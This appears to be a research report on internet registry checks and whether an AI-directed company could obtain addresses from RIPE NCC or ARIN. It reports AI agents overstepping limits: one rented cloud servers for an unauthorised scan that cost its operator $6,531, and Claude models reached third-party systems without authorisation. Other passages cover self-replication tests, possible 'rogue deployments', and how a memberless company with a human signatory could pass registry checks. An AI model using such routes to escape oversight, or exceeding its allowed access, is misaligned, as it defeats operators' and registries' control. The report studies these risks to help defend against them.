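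Bayern concedes that leaving the 90-day rule off the list may have been an oversight. If so, a legislature could close the gap with one line. Some lawyers think courts would close it first, either because a company with nobody in it falls too far outside legal experience or because judges would fear what autonomous machines might do. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejects both reasons as predictions of how courts would rule. Bayern reads the text carefully, but judges often interpret statutes by what legislators must have meant, and it is hard to believe that anyone drafting a rule for grieving families meant to authorise a company with nobody in it.

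An LLC shields its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own negligence. Bayern thinks that a designer who launches an unreasonably dangerous system could be liable with or without the company. The statute requires an LLC to have an office and an agent in the state who can accept court papers. Bayern suggests that states could also require such companies, as a condition of continuing to exist, to accept legal documents electronically, pay an annual fee, and satisfy court judgments.

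Outside the US, the question depends on each country's company law. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* responds to Bayern from the perspective of Swiss law. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a later paper by Bayern, Burri, Häusermann and three others, also covers Germany and the UK. This matters to RIPE NCC because most of its members are from countries where the American statute doesn't apply.

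In July 2026 John Nay, founder of Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, published an article on a legal entity for AI agents. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall Nay's 2023 argument that several states have no clear legal bar to an AI agent running a company by itself. Many American companies are formed in Delaware, which lies in ARIN's region. If the state created a company type for AI agents, such a company could meet ARIN's legal formation requirement without relying on a gap in a statute.

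An AI-directed entity would still need a person to sign for it. Software can't meet RIPE NCC's rules on authorised representatives, so the registry should refuse a memberless company that applies without a human signatory. ARIN also accepts requests only from an authorised contact. An unflagged request from software using a contact's name could conceivably go through, but only because nobody checked, and the name would have to be false or belong to someone else.

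A memberless company that appointed a human signatory would do much better. The signatory could truthfully give their name and position, and the company would be real. Neither registry asks who the members are, so neither would learn that the company had none. RIPE NCC's outside suppliers might find no shareholders, but that wouldn't necessarily look strange, because many company registers don't publish owners.

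A memberless company would solve the AI system's problem of an untrustworthy director, because a representative with limited power to sign doesn't own the company and can't wind it up or sell its addresses without exceeding that power. The memberless company therefore helps little in getting past the registry and more afterwards. Most of the people it deals with, above all its bank, would be harder to satisfy.

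### What models have managed in tests

The most relevant tests of whether AI systems can carry out these steps come from work on self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other machines and keeps running there. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the skills this would take. Its tasks include passing the "know your customer" checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

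The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. So they were strongest at the sort of work a registry application involves, such as forms, accounts and payments.

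The AI Security Institute warns that these tests are simplified versions of the real tasks. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world or would try to. A simulated identity check also doesn't show how a model would fare with a suspicious analyst on Zoom.

These results are now more than a year old, as is the evidence in the most systematic review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). It rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", based on two 2025 studies that disagreed. Pan and colleagues found signs of the ability, while Black and colleagues judged in the RepliBench paper that models fell short.

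Neither study covered the whole chain, from acquiring resources to avoiding detection. According to the review, it may also be impossible to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities responsibly. That applies here too, since testing whether an AI system could deceive ARIN would mean letting one try.

A newer experiment is more impressive. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, reports models that broke into other computers and installed working copies of themselves. In one case, the copies spread in a chain across machines in different places. Live in the Future, which attributes the work to the research group Palisade, gives a success rate of 81% for an Anthropic model. It also says the conditions were favourable, because the researchers told the agents to replicate, and the target machines ran software with a known kind of weakness and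 had the graphics processors needed to run a model. A system acting by itself would have to find such machines first.

Self-replication of this kind avoids the registry altogether. It shows that setting up servers and getting software to run on them is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models. Configuring a router for one prefix and two providers is routine by comparison. It is still unclear how well a model would handle weeks of correspondence with people who can ask it anything, which RepliBench wasn't designed to measure.

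### A registration on a practice network

There is no documented case of an AI-directed entity holding an ASN or addresses from RIPE NCC or ARIN. This is weak evidence that no such entity exists, because the registries don't ask who makes a company's decisions, and a company whose human partner signs everything looks like any other in the register.

The closest case to an AI agent facing these checks happened on DN42, a network hobbyists run to practise the techniques of the real internet. Its participants register numbers in a shared database and exchange routes over BGP, but the numbers have no standing outside DN42. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that asked to join on 9 May 2026 because its user wanted an index of the network. People register on DN42 by writing code in a repository. The agent said its instructions didn't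 allow this and asked the administrators to do it instead, but they told it to read the guide.

The agent later sent a registration request after all. Meanwhile it had rented five powerful servers from Amazon for the scan, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Causes $6,531 AWS Bill by Attempting Unauthorized Network Scan*, and the participants amused themselves by feeding it nonsense. Its operator shut it down after a day and was billed $6,531.30. At least one participant had wondered at the start whether the request came from an agent, since parts of it read more like a scam.

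Lan Tian reports that two months earlier another agent had filed a correct registration on its operator's behalf, but its network never appeared in DN42's routing table, so it had apparently never connected to anyone. DN42 is far more relaxed than a real registry, and two agents are too few to generalize from. Still, the agent that registered correctly was stuck at the next step, where another network has to agree to exchange routes. On the real internet, providers do this for money, which should make it easier.

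Whisper Security runs AS219419 and already uses an IPv6 allocation from RIPE NCC partly to give each of its AI agents its own network identity. The registered holder is a Dutch company, viaGraph b.v., and nothing suggests that an AI system runs it. But a network full of agents looks the same from outside as one that an agent directs.

### Does an AI system need its own numbers?

An AI system could rent a server for a few euros a month and never deal with a registry. If the hosting company closed the account, the system could open another elsewhere, lease addresses from a careless broker, or find a host that tolerates abuse and doesn't care what its customers are. On this view, the registries' checks apply to a process that an AI system has no reason to go through.

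*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from February 2026, defines self-replication as deploying a model's weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. An AI system can do all of that using machines and addresses registered to someone else. Its scarcest resource would probably be graphics processors, which an ASN doesn't provide.

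AI systems may not need to rent computers. The evaluation group METR spent a month in early 2026 studying the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. Such a deployment would use the companies' own computers.

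Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during hacking tests that turned out to have internet access. The models did not need their own network in any of the four.

Registration also has drawbacks that matter more to an AI system than to an honest company. It takes a week or two, puts a company's name on the public record, and in most of the arrangements above involves a human who might talk. Human criminals have weighed similar drawbacks, and most of the hosts that Spamhaus now tracks have chosen not to own all of their infrastructure.

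Yet Stark's successors went back to RIPE NCC for membership and a new ASN when they could have leased, presumably because they had customers to keep. An AI system that sold hosting and needed stable addresses would have the same reason. Having its own ASN and addresses would also help with persistence, the part of RepliBench where models were weak in 2025, because with two upstream providers it could lose one and stay online. Renting from several hosts at once could give it much the same protection for less money, unless those hosts became good at recognising AI-directed customers.

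So the objection holds for an AI system whose only goal is to keep running, but is weaker for one whose goal is to run a hosting business. Even the first kind depends on a registry indirectly, because whoever rents it a server uses IP addresses that a registry issued. That host has already passed the checks. If it ignores complaints about its AI-directed customer, RIPE NCC and ARIN have no more grounds to act than if the customer were human.

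## Proposals for stricter checks, and what they would cost

More than three years after Golestan pleaded guilty, ARIN was still seeing smaller versions of the same fraud. In the transcript of ARIN's April 2025 meeting (ARIN, 2025), Sweeting described people who used false names to register ten companies in Wyoming through registered agents. Each company got an IPv6 block and a /24 from the reserve for IPv6 transition, and joined the IPv4 waiting list. They then merged the companies into one organisation that held everything. If each of the ten got a /22 from the waiting list, the group would have 10,240 addresses from that source alone, which it could sell for about $250,000 at October 2026 prices once the five-year bar on transfers had passed.

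Stricter identity checks would make that scheme much harder, but they would do less to stop a host like WorkTitans, which had a real director and real documents.

### Sponsors that must check their customers

Small organisations could once get an ASN or addresses without becoming RIPE NCC members, and RIPE NCC often lost track of them afterwards. Schmidt recalls that changes of use or ownership could go unnoticed and that errors crept into the register. The RIPE community responded in 2009 by introducing the sponsoring system, under which these holders sign contracts with sponsoring LIRs. RIPE NCC can now ask a sponsor about each holder, but no formal policy requires the sponsor to have the information.

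A binding duty could make sponsors identify the people behind each customer, keep the evidence and produce it in an audit. It would be most useful against a host whose sponsor never checked who was behind it. Hypercore, the company that took over Aeza's address ranges, may have been a sponsored customer. PQ Hosting Plus and WorkTitans were members themselves, so the duty wouldn't have applied to them. It would also achieve little where the sponsor is helping the host. The private e-mail address behind PQ Hosting, UFO Hosting and THE.Hosting belonged to somebody who ran two LIRs.

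Customers can also leave a strict sponsor. According to RIPE minutes, about 500 sponsored holders dropped out after RIPE NCC began charging for each ASN, and another 1,100 changed sponsor. Some of the 500 may only have given up unused numbers. But if a €50 annual charge can make 1,100 customers change sponsor, an awkward interview probably can too, so RIPE NCC would have to apply the duty to every sponsor and audit some of them.

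RIPE NCC has started with work it can automate. De Wit writes that the registry is extending its alerts about changes to company details to cover sponsored holders. In August 2026, community members were still arguing on a mailing list about whether it should go further.

### Beneficial owners

A registry could also ask who ultimately owns or controls each applicant and check the answer, as banks do. Aeza would have been an easy case, because RIPE NCC could have recorded its three owners and recognised them if they applied again through another company.

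An owner check on WorkTitans would have led to its director, who wasn't under sanctions and who, according to FIOD, was also its indirect sole shareholder. RIPE NCC would have needed bank records or private messages to link the director to the Neculiti brothers. An honest human partner of an AI system would also pass the check, but a company with no members would fail or at least have to explain its ownership.

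Most of the work would fall on the company registers, which the UK, the US and the EU have been changing in different directions.

Companies House, the British company register, used to accept directors' names without checking that they belonged to real people. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity through a government service or an authorised agent. People with significant control, generally those with more than a quarter of the shares or votes, must also verify theirs. Existing directors must do so when their company next makes its annual confirmation of its details, so the first round was due to end in November 2026. Companies House expected it to cover six to seven million people.

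The reform makes RIPE NCC's check of an applicant against the British register more informative, because a director's name should now belong to a real person. It would have blocked an officer like Golestan's Brian Sherman. But Ivan Neculiti, a real person, could presumably have verified his identity and founded Stark anyway, as could a paid director. Company formation agents also do some of the verification, and their business includes selling ready-made companies, though they must be supervised under money-laundering law.

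The US, by contrast, has relaxed its ownership reporting rules. From January 2024 the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the US, whoever owns it, and kept the duty only for foreign companies registered to do business there. The Wyoming companies that Sweeting described would now be exempt. The change had little direct effect on ARIN, because the database was never public and ARIN would have had no right to search it, but police lost a quick way to find out whether the same person owned or controlled all ten companies.

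The EU Court of Justice ended general public access to registers of beneficial owners in 2022, on privacy grounds. A 2024 directive gave member states until July 2026 to restore access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and anyone who is about to do business with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering. RIPE NCC might fit the latter description, but many of its members are in non-EU countries with no comparable register.

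### The price of acting like a bank

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, explicitly requires verification of registration data for domain names, which are a separate system from IP addresses and have different registries. Supporters of wider checks sometimes say that the law already requires them. Andrew (2025), in *beIN && RIPE NCC && Notorious Markets*, read NIS2 as requiring customer checks.

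In the same thread, Alex de Joode warned that the law might still change to give RIPE NCC a gatekeeper role like that of the banks if its members didn't tighten their own rules. De Joode estimated that about 25% of Dutch banks' employees do gatekeeping work, and expected membership fees to rise if RIPE NCC had to do the same.

Such a change would cost ARIN about $4 million a year, on a high estimate. ARIN had 106 employees when fully staffed in April 2026, and the estimate assumes that a quarter of that number, about 26 people, would cost $150,000 each, including overheads. That is about $160 a year for each of the 25,085 organisations that ARIN's *2025 Annual Report* counts as service members, compared with $275 for the smallest plan. The estimate is high because ARIN's analysts already do some of this checking and a registry has no daily payments to monitor.

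The comparison with banks is also disputed. In August 2026 Suresh Ramasubramanian again compared RIPE NCC to a bank manager, who has to ask what a loan is for. Nick (2026) replied that a bank isn't a registration authority, and that an address, unlike money, doesn't vanish when its holder leaves. That is a good reason not to copy banks' lending rules, but a weaker argument against asking who owns an applicant, because the registry is responsible for keeping accurate records of holders.

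### A video call for every applicant

ARIN could hold a video call with everyone who asks for an Org ID. It received about 240 requests a month in 2025 and sent about 35 to its integrity team, so the change would add some 205 cases a month. ARIN hasn't published how long a case takes, so the table assumes one to three hours to arrange the call, check the papers, talk to the applicant and write it up. It also assumes that an employee works 140 hours a month and costs $150,000 a year.

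| Staff time per case | Extra hours a month | Extra employees | Extra cost a year | Cost per service member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 205 | 1.5 | $220,000 | $9 |
| 2 hours | 410 | 2.9 | $440,000 | $18 |
| 3 hours | 615 | 4.4 | $660,000 | $26 |

The actual cost is probably closer to the first row than the last, because the integrity team gets the difficult cases and most of the others would involve a short conversation with a small, legitimate internet provider. If ARIN charged applicants instead of its members, the $50 fee would rise by $75 to $230.

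Even the first row would add noticeable work for a small department. Registration Services has about ten people, and ARIN reports that they handled more than 19,000 tickets in a year. A call for every applicant would add about 2,460 appointments, many of them with people in other time zones.

The calls needn't cause long delays, judging by another check that ARIN has tightened. Thieves had been taking over organisations' mail servers, sometimes for only a minute, to approve their own access to a shared contact record. On some accounts they had changed or added route authorisations. ARIN stopped accepting e-mail as proof. Somebody already on the record must now approve the newcomer, or the newcomer and a colleague must join a Zoom call. In the transcript of ARIN's April 2026 meeting, Sweeting said that staff resolved 82% of these requests in less than a day. Of 661 requests, 111 remained unresolved,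 mostly because the person never joined a call. The 82% figure makes the calls look a little faster than they are, because it includes approvals by colleagues, which take less time.

Universal calls would have been a serious obstacle for the people behind the Wyoming companies and for Golestan, who would have needed faces for ten invented chief executives. Radcliffe told the April 2025 meeting that such applicants were good at making fake LinkedIn profiles and websites, and that AI was making the problem much harder. A call is harder to fake, at least while staff can still recognise a synthetic face. It would not have stopped a real director such as Zinad, or a person hired to represent an AI system.

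The calls would also drive away some honest applicants. Radcliffe said that the overwhelming majority of people who had been through one were very appreciative, but that leaves out anyone who gave up to avoid the call. If only 5% of the newly called applicants gave up, that would be about 120 a year, and ARIN couldn't tell from the number alone whether they were fraudsters or small businesses.

The registry could call a random tenth of the applicants who raise no concern to estimate how many invented people its present review lets through. This would take much less work, about 20 calls a month.

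RIPE NCC already does something like this for existing members. It completed 2,825 assisted registry checks in 2025, more than three times the number of new accounts it opened, so a call with each new member would be a modest addition. However, it has been preparing to make these checks self-service so that it can cover every member every two years instead of every five. Members would then confirm their details more often, but fewer would have to speak to anybody.

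### Yearly declarations

At the April 2026 meeting, Kevin Blumberg suggested a much cheaper measure, in which holders of ARIN's reserved addresses would declare once a year that they still use them within the region and for the permitted purpose. Blumberg helps run the Toronto internet exchange, which has addresses from another reserve, for exchanges and other critical infrastructure. In Blumberg's eight years there, ARIN had checked every year that the exchange's e-mail address worked but had never asked whether it still used its reserved addresses.

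By the end of 2025 ARIN had issued 3,168 /24s for IPv6 transition and 300 for critical infrastructure, so requiring a yearly declaration for each block would produce about 3,500 declarations a year. ARIN could send the requests automatically and compare the answers with public BGP routes. The comparison would immediately show which holders claim to be moving to IPv6 but announce no IPv6 routes. If one answer in ten needed a closer look, staff would review about 350 a year.

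Sweeting reported that 286 suspected misuses of the transition reserve were already awaiting review at the end of May 2025. The team had completed 23 reviews in the first five months of the year, and at that rate the backlog would take about five years to clear. Declarations could shorten it, because some holders have misunderstood the rules and would return the addresses or correct their use when reminded.

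A dishonest holder would tick the box anyway, and the declaration would then be useful mainly as evidence, because it is harder to plead ignorance of a rule after signing it every year. ARIN already has a similar requirement for a company that acquires a holder of transition addresses, which must provide a notarised statement that it understands the restrictions. The declaration would not apply to WorkTitans or any other host that uses ordinary addresses.

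### Shared bans

Someone RIPE NCC bans for lying can apply to ARIN, and vice versa. Radcliffe's team exchanges lessons and good practice with the other registries, according to Joe Westover, the team's director at ARIN. The registries could go further by sharing a list of banned people and companies.

The list would have been most useful in 2019, when ARIN revoked the Channel Partners' addresses. RIPE NCC had admitted at least five of the same companies, and it would have learned from ARIN's warning that their officers didn't exist. The list wouldn't stop a company that gave true information, and it would do little to stop someone who had been caught lying from returning with a new company and somebody else's passport.

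A ban list shared by the five registries would also be short. In 2025 RIPE NCC ended three memberships and blocked one application over untruthful information. At that rate, five-year bans would put about 20 entries on the list, compared with RIPE NCC's roughly 20,000 members. The registries would take on legal risk for this small gain. EU data protection law restricts who may process information about criminal offences, and RIPE NCC would be sending it to four organisations outside the EU. People who share a name with someone on the list would have to prove to all five registries that they are someone else. Only about one in 87 of RIPE NCC's sanctions alerts has led to a confirmed freeze, so such mistaken matches would not be rare.

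RIPE NCC and ARIN could get much of the benefit by telling each other about individual cases of proven fraud, especially when the same company holds numbers from both.

### Prosecuting false statements

In April 2026, John Curran asked members whether ARIN should do more to prosecute people who lie to get addresses. He said this would take many more staff hours at first, but the number of cases might later fall. He also acknowledged that some people who appear to have lied may have misunderstood.

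No member answered him directly in the discussion that followed, but Rob Seastrom, a trustee, said that one of the two complaints he often hears is that somebody else is openly getting away with breaking rules the complainant obeys.

The Micfo case, a large prosecution, took almost five years from discovery to sentence. Micfo paid $350,000 towards ARIN's costs in the arbitration alone, enough to pay for more than a year and a half of video calls at the lower estimate. Most cases would be simpler, but prosecutors would have less reason to pursue them. A lie told to get one /24 involves about $6,200, while the Wyoming scheme could reach a quarter of a million dollars and involves several false names.

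There is little evidence that prosecution deters people. Sweeting reported in June 2025 that fraud against the registry had escalated, less than two years after the court sent Golestan to prison. This suggests that his conviction did little to deter others, although a single conviction may only have shown people how rarely ARIN goes to court. Regular prosecutions of smaller frauds might work better because applicants would think they were more likely to be prosecuted.

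They could also reduce the number of tips ARIN receives. Radcliffe said that some of the best tips come from people ARIN has caught, who then report their friends. People may talk more freely when they expect a polite call and a deadline to fix the problem than when they expect a subpoena. But prosecutors, unlike ARIN, can offer leniency in return for names.

None of this poses a risk to a host that makes no false statement. In practice, it also poses no risk to many people abroad, who make up a large share of the applicants Radcliffe's team sees.

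### Checks by upstream providers and data centres

Checks by the companies that can disconnect a customer could matter more than the registry's. One phone call might have prevented the forged order of July 2025. A data centre that asked who owned the servers in its racks might have found out who really ran a shell company, or at least obtained the name of someone to hold responsible.

Identity checks work only if the provider wants to know who its customer is. Nesterenko had once described Zinad as part of MIRhosting's legal team, so MIRhosting would have learned nothing new about WorkTitans from an identity check. Abuse-tolerant hosts also set up decoy providers, which could pass a check and then vouch for the real customer. An effective rule would have to make upstream providers trace the chain down to whoever runs the servers.

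In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out servers and other computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. Such a rule would also cover customers who never deal with a registry, including an AI system that rents its servers. Small hosting companies would have to run these checks too, without the millions of accounts over which a large cloud provider can spread the cost.

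Stricter providers also send people back to the registry with more urgent requests. In *ARIN again being impossible. Why are they so difficult?*, Palmer (2026) describes having to change providers quickly because a hosting company was leaving its building. The new provider required signed route authorisations for every address block, and Palmer couldn't sign them until ARIN had accepted documents for addresses registered in the 1990s.

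### Old operators and missing papers

ARIN asked Palmer for proof that the company was in good standing, rejected the document he supplied, and asked for one that he said the state didn't issue. His hardest case was a /24 that had come with a 20% share in a Canadian company. The person who bought the share with him had died, as had two of the four registered contacts. After he complained publicly, ARIN offered to get in touch and had resolved one of the problems by the next day.

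Other operators in the thread had been through the same thing and mostly defended ARIN. Jess Basl needed years to prove that one company was the successor of another, and succeeded because an old accountant remembered which filing cabinet held the minutes. Gary Buhrmaster's organisation had changed its name, telephone numbers and e-mail addresses, and the postal service had changed its street address. Both thought the process was necessary because thieves look for neglected blocks like these.

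These checks are on old holders and take far longer than a new company's application, but many proposals would eventually apply to holders as well as applicants. About 14,000 organisations use ARIN's services without a contract, mostly because they got their addresses before ARIN existed. Sweeting told the April 2026 meeting that more than 12,000 of them hold a single /24. A fraud check that takes a year of correspondence would be out of proportion to a /24 worth $6,200, especially for a school or small business that has used it quietly since 1994.

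ARIN also has other work to fund with the same money. In December 2025 an analyst mistakenly gave one organisation's block to another. An outside audit then found that ARIN's systems fell well short of the controls used for financial accounts, and ARIN began planning to rebuild them.

RIPE NCC can currently accept papers from the local authorities in a disputed territory. A stricter rule that every company must match an official register, or that every owner must appear in one, would exclude people who live where no widely recognised state keeps such a register. In 2025, RIPE NCC found 196 member organisations that it couldn't match with a business register. Some may have been fraudulent, but automatic refusal would have treated them all as fraudulent.

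### Passports and private companies

Individuals would give up more privacy than companies. In April 2024 RIPE NCC sent sponsoring LIRs links for their individual customers to upload identity documents to iDenfy. Cavadore (2024), in *End user (natural person) ID check*, objected that nobody had explained how iDenfy would process or store the documents, and that the site ran on Amazon's servers. Lennart Seitz asked why a German company could prove its existence with a register extract that anyone can buy for a few euros, while an individual had to upload a passport.

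James Kennedy, then chief registry officer, answered that no public register of individuals exists. He said that manual checks had taken a lot of staff time and that iDenfy was subject to EU data protection law. These are reasonable answers, but each new check would create another copy of somebody's passport, even if iDenfy deletes it after 14 days. Members also complained that the sponsor had often identified the customer already. One suggested that RIPE NCC share iDenfy's result with the sponsor, which would reduce the work and the number of copies if the customer agreed.

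Another member asked why RIPE NCC didn't consider the EU's official electronic identity system. EU countries are due to offer their citizens a digital identity wallet around the end of 2026. Applicants could use one to prove their name without handing over an image of a whole identity document. Applicants from the rest of RIPE NCC's region would still need another method.

### Moving to leased addresses

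An applicant who dislikes one registry's rules can often go to another. Eddie Stauble, an address broker, told ARIN's April 2025 meeting about customers who wanted to use addresses outside ARIN's region but didn't hold the /22 that ARIN requires inside it. His firm usually sends them to RIPE NCC, where they sometimes buy a block that originally came from ARIN. Stauble had proposed lowering the minimum to a /24 to help such small organisations. Tina Morris of Amazon's cloud division opposed this, saying the existing requirement wasn't a very high bar.

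An abuse-tolerant host can lease a /24 for about $150 a month and have its provider announce it, without applying to a registry. Each extra document or call that a registry requires makes leasing more attractive. A host that leases keeps operating, but the registry loses the kind of record that helped researchers trace Stark's successors. This is probably the strongest practical argument against raising admission standards alone.

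The registries could respond by making lessors register and check their tenants. De Joode pointed out that RIPE NCC's members could change the policy on leased numbers themselves. Leasing platforms can enforce a rule when they want to. One blocked ARIN's entire transition reserve as soon as staff explained the problem, and Radcliffe said that IPXO, a platform that sponsors ARIN's meetings, also refuses to lease those addresses. But checking tenants would cost more than blocking a range of addresses, which takes only one filter. A platform would have to pay people to find out who is behind each tenant, and some of its competitors would not do these checks.
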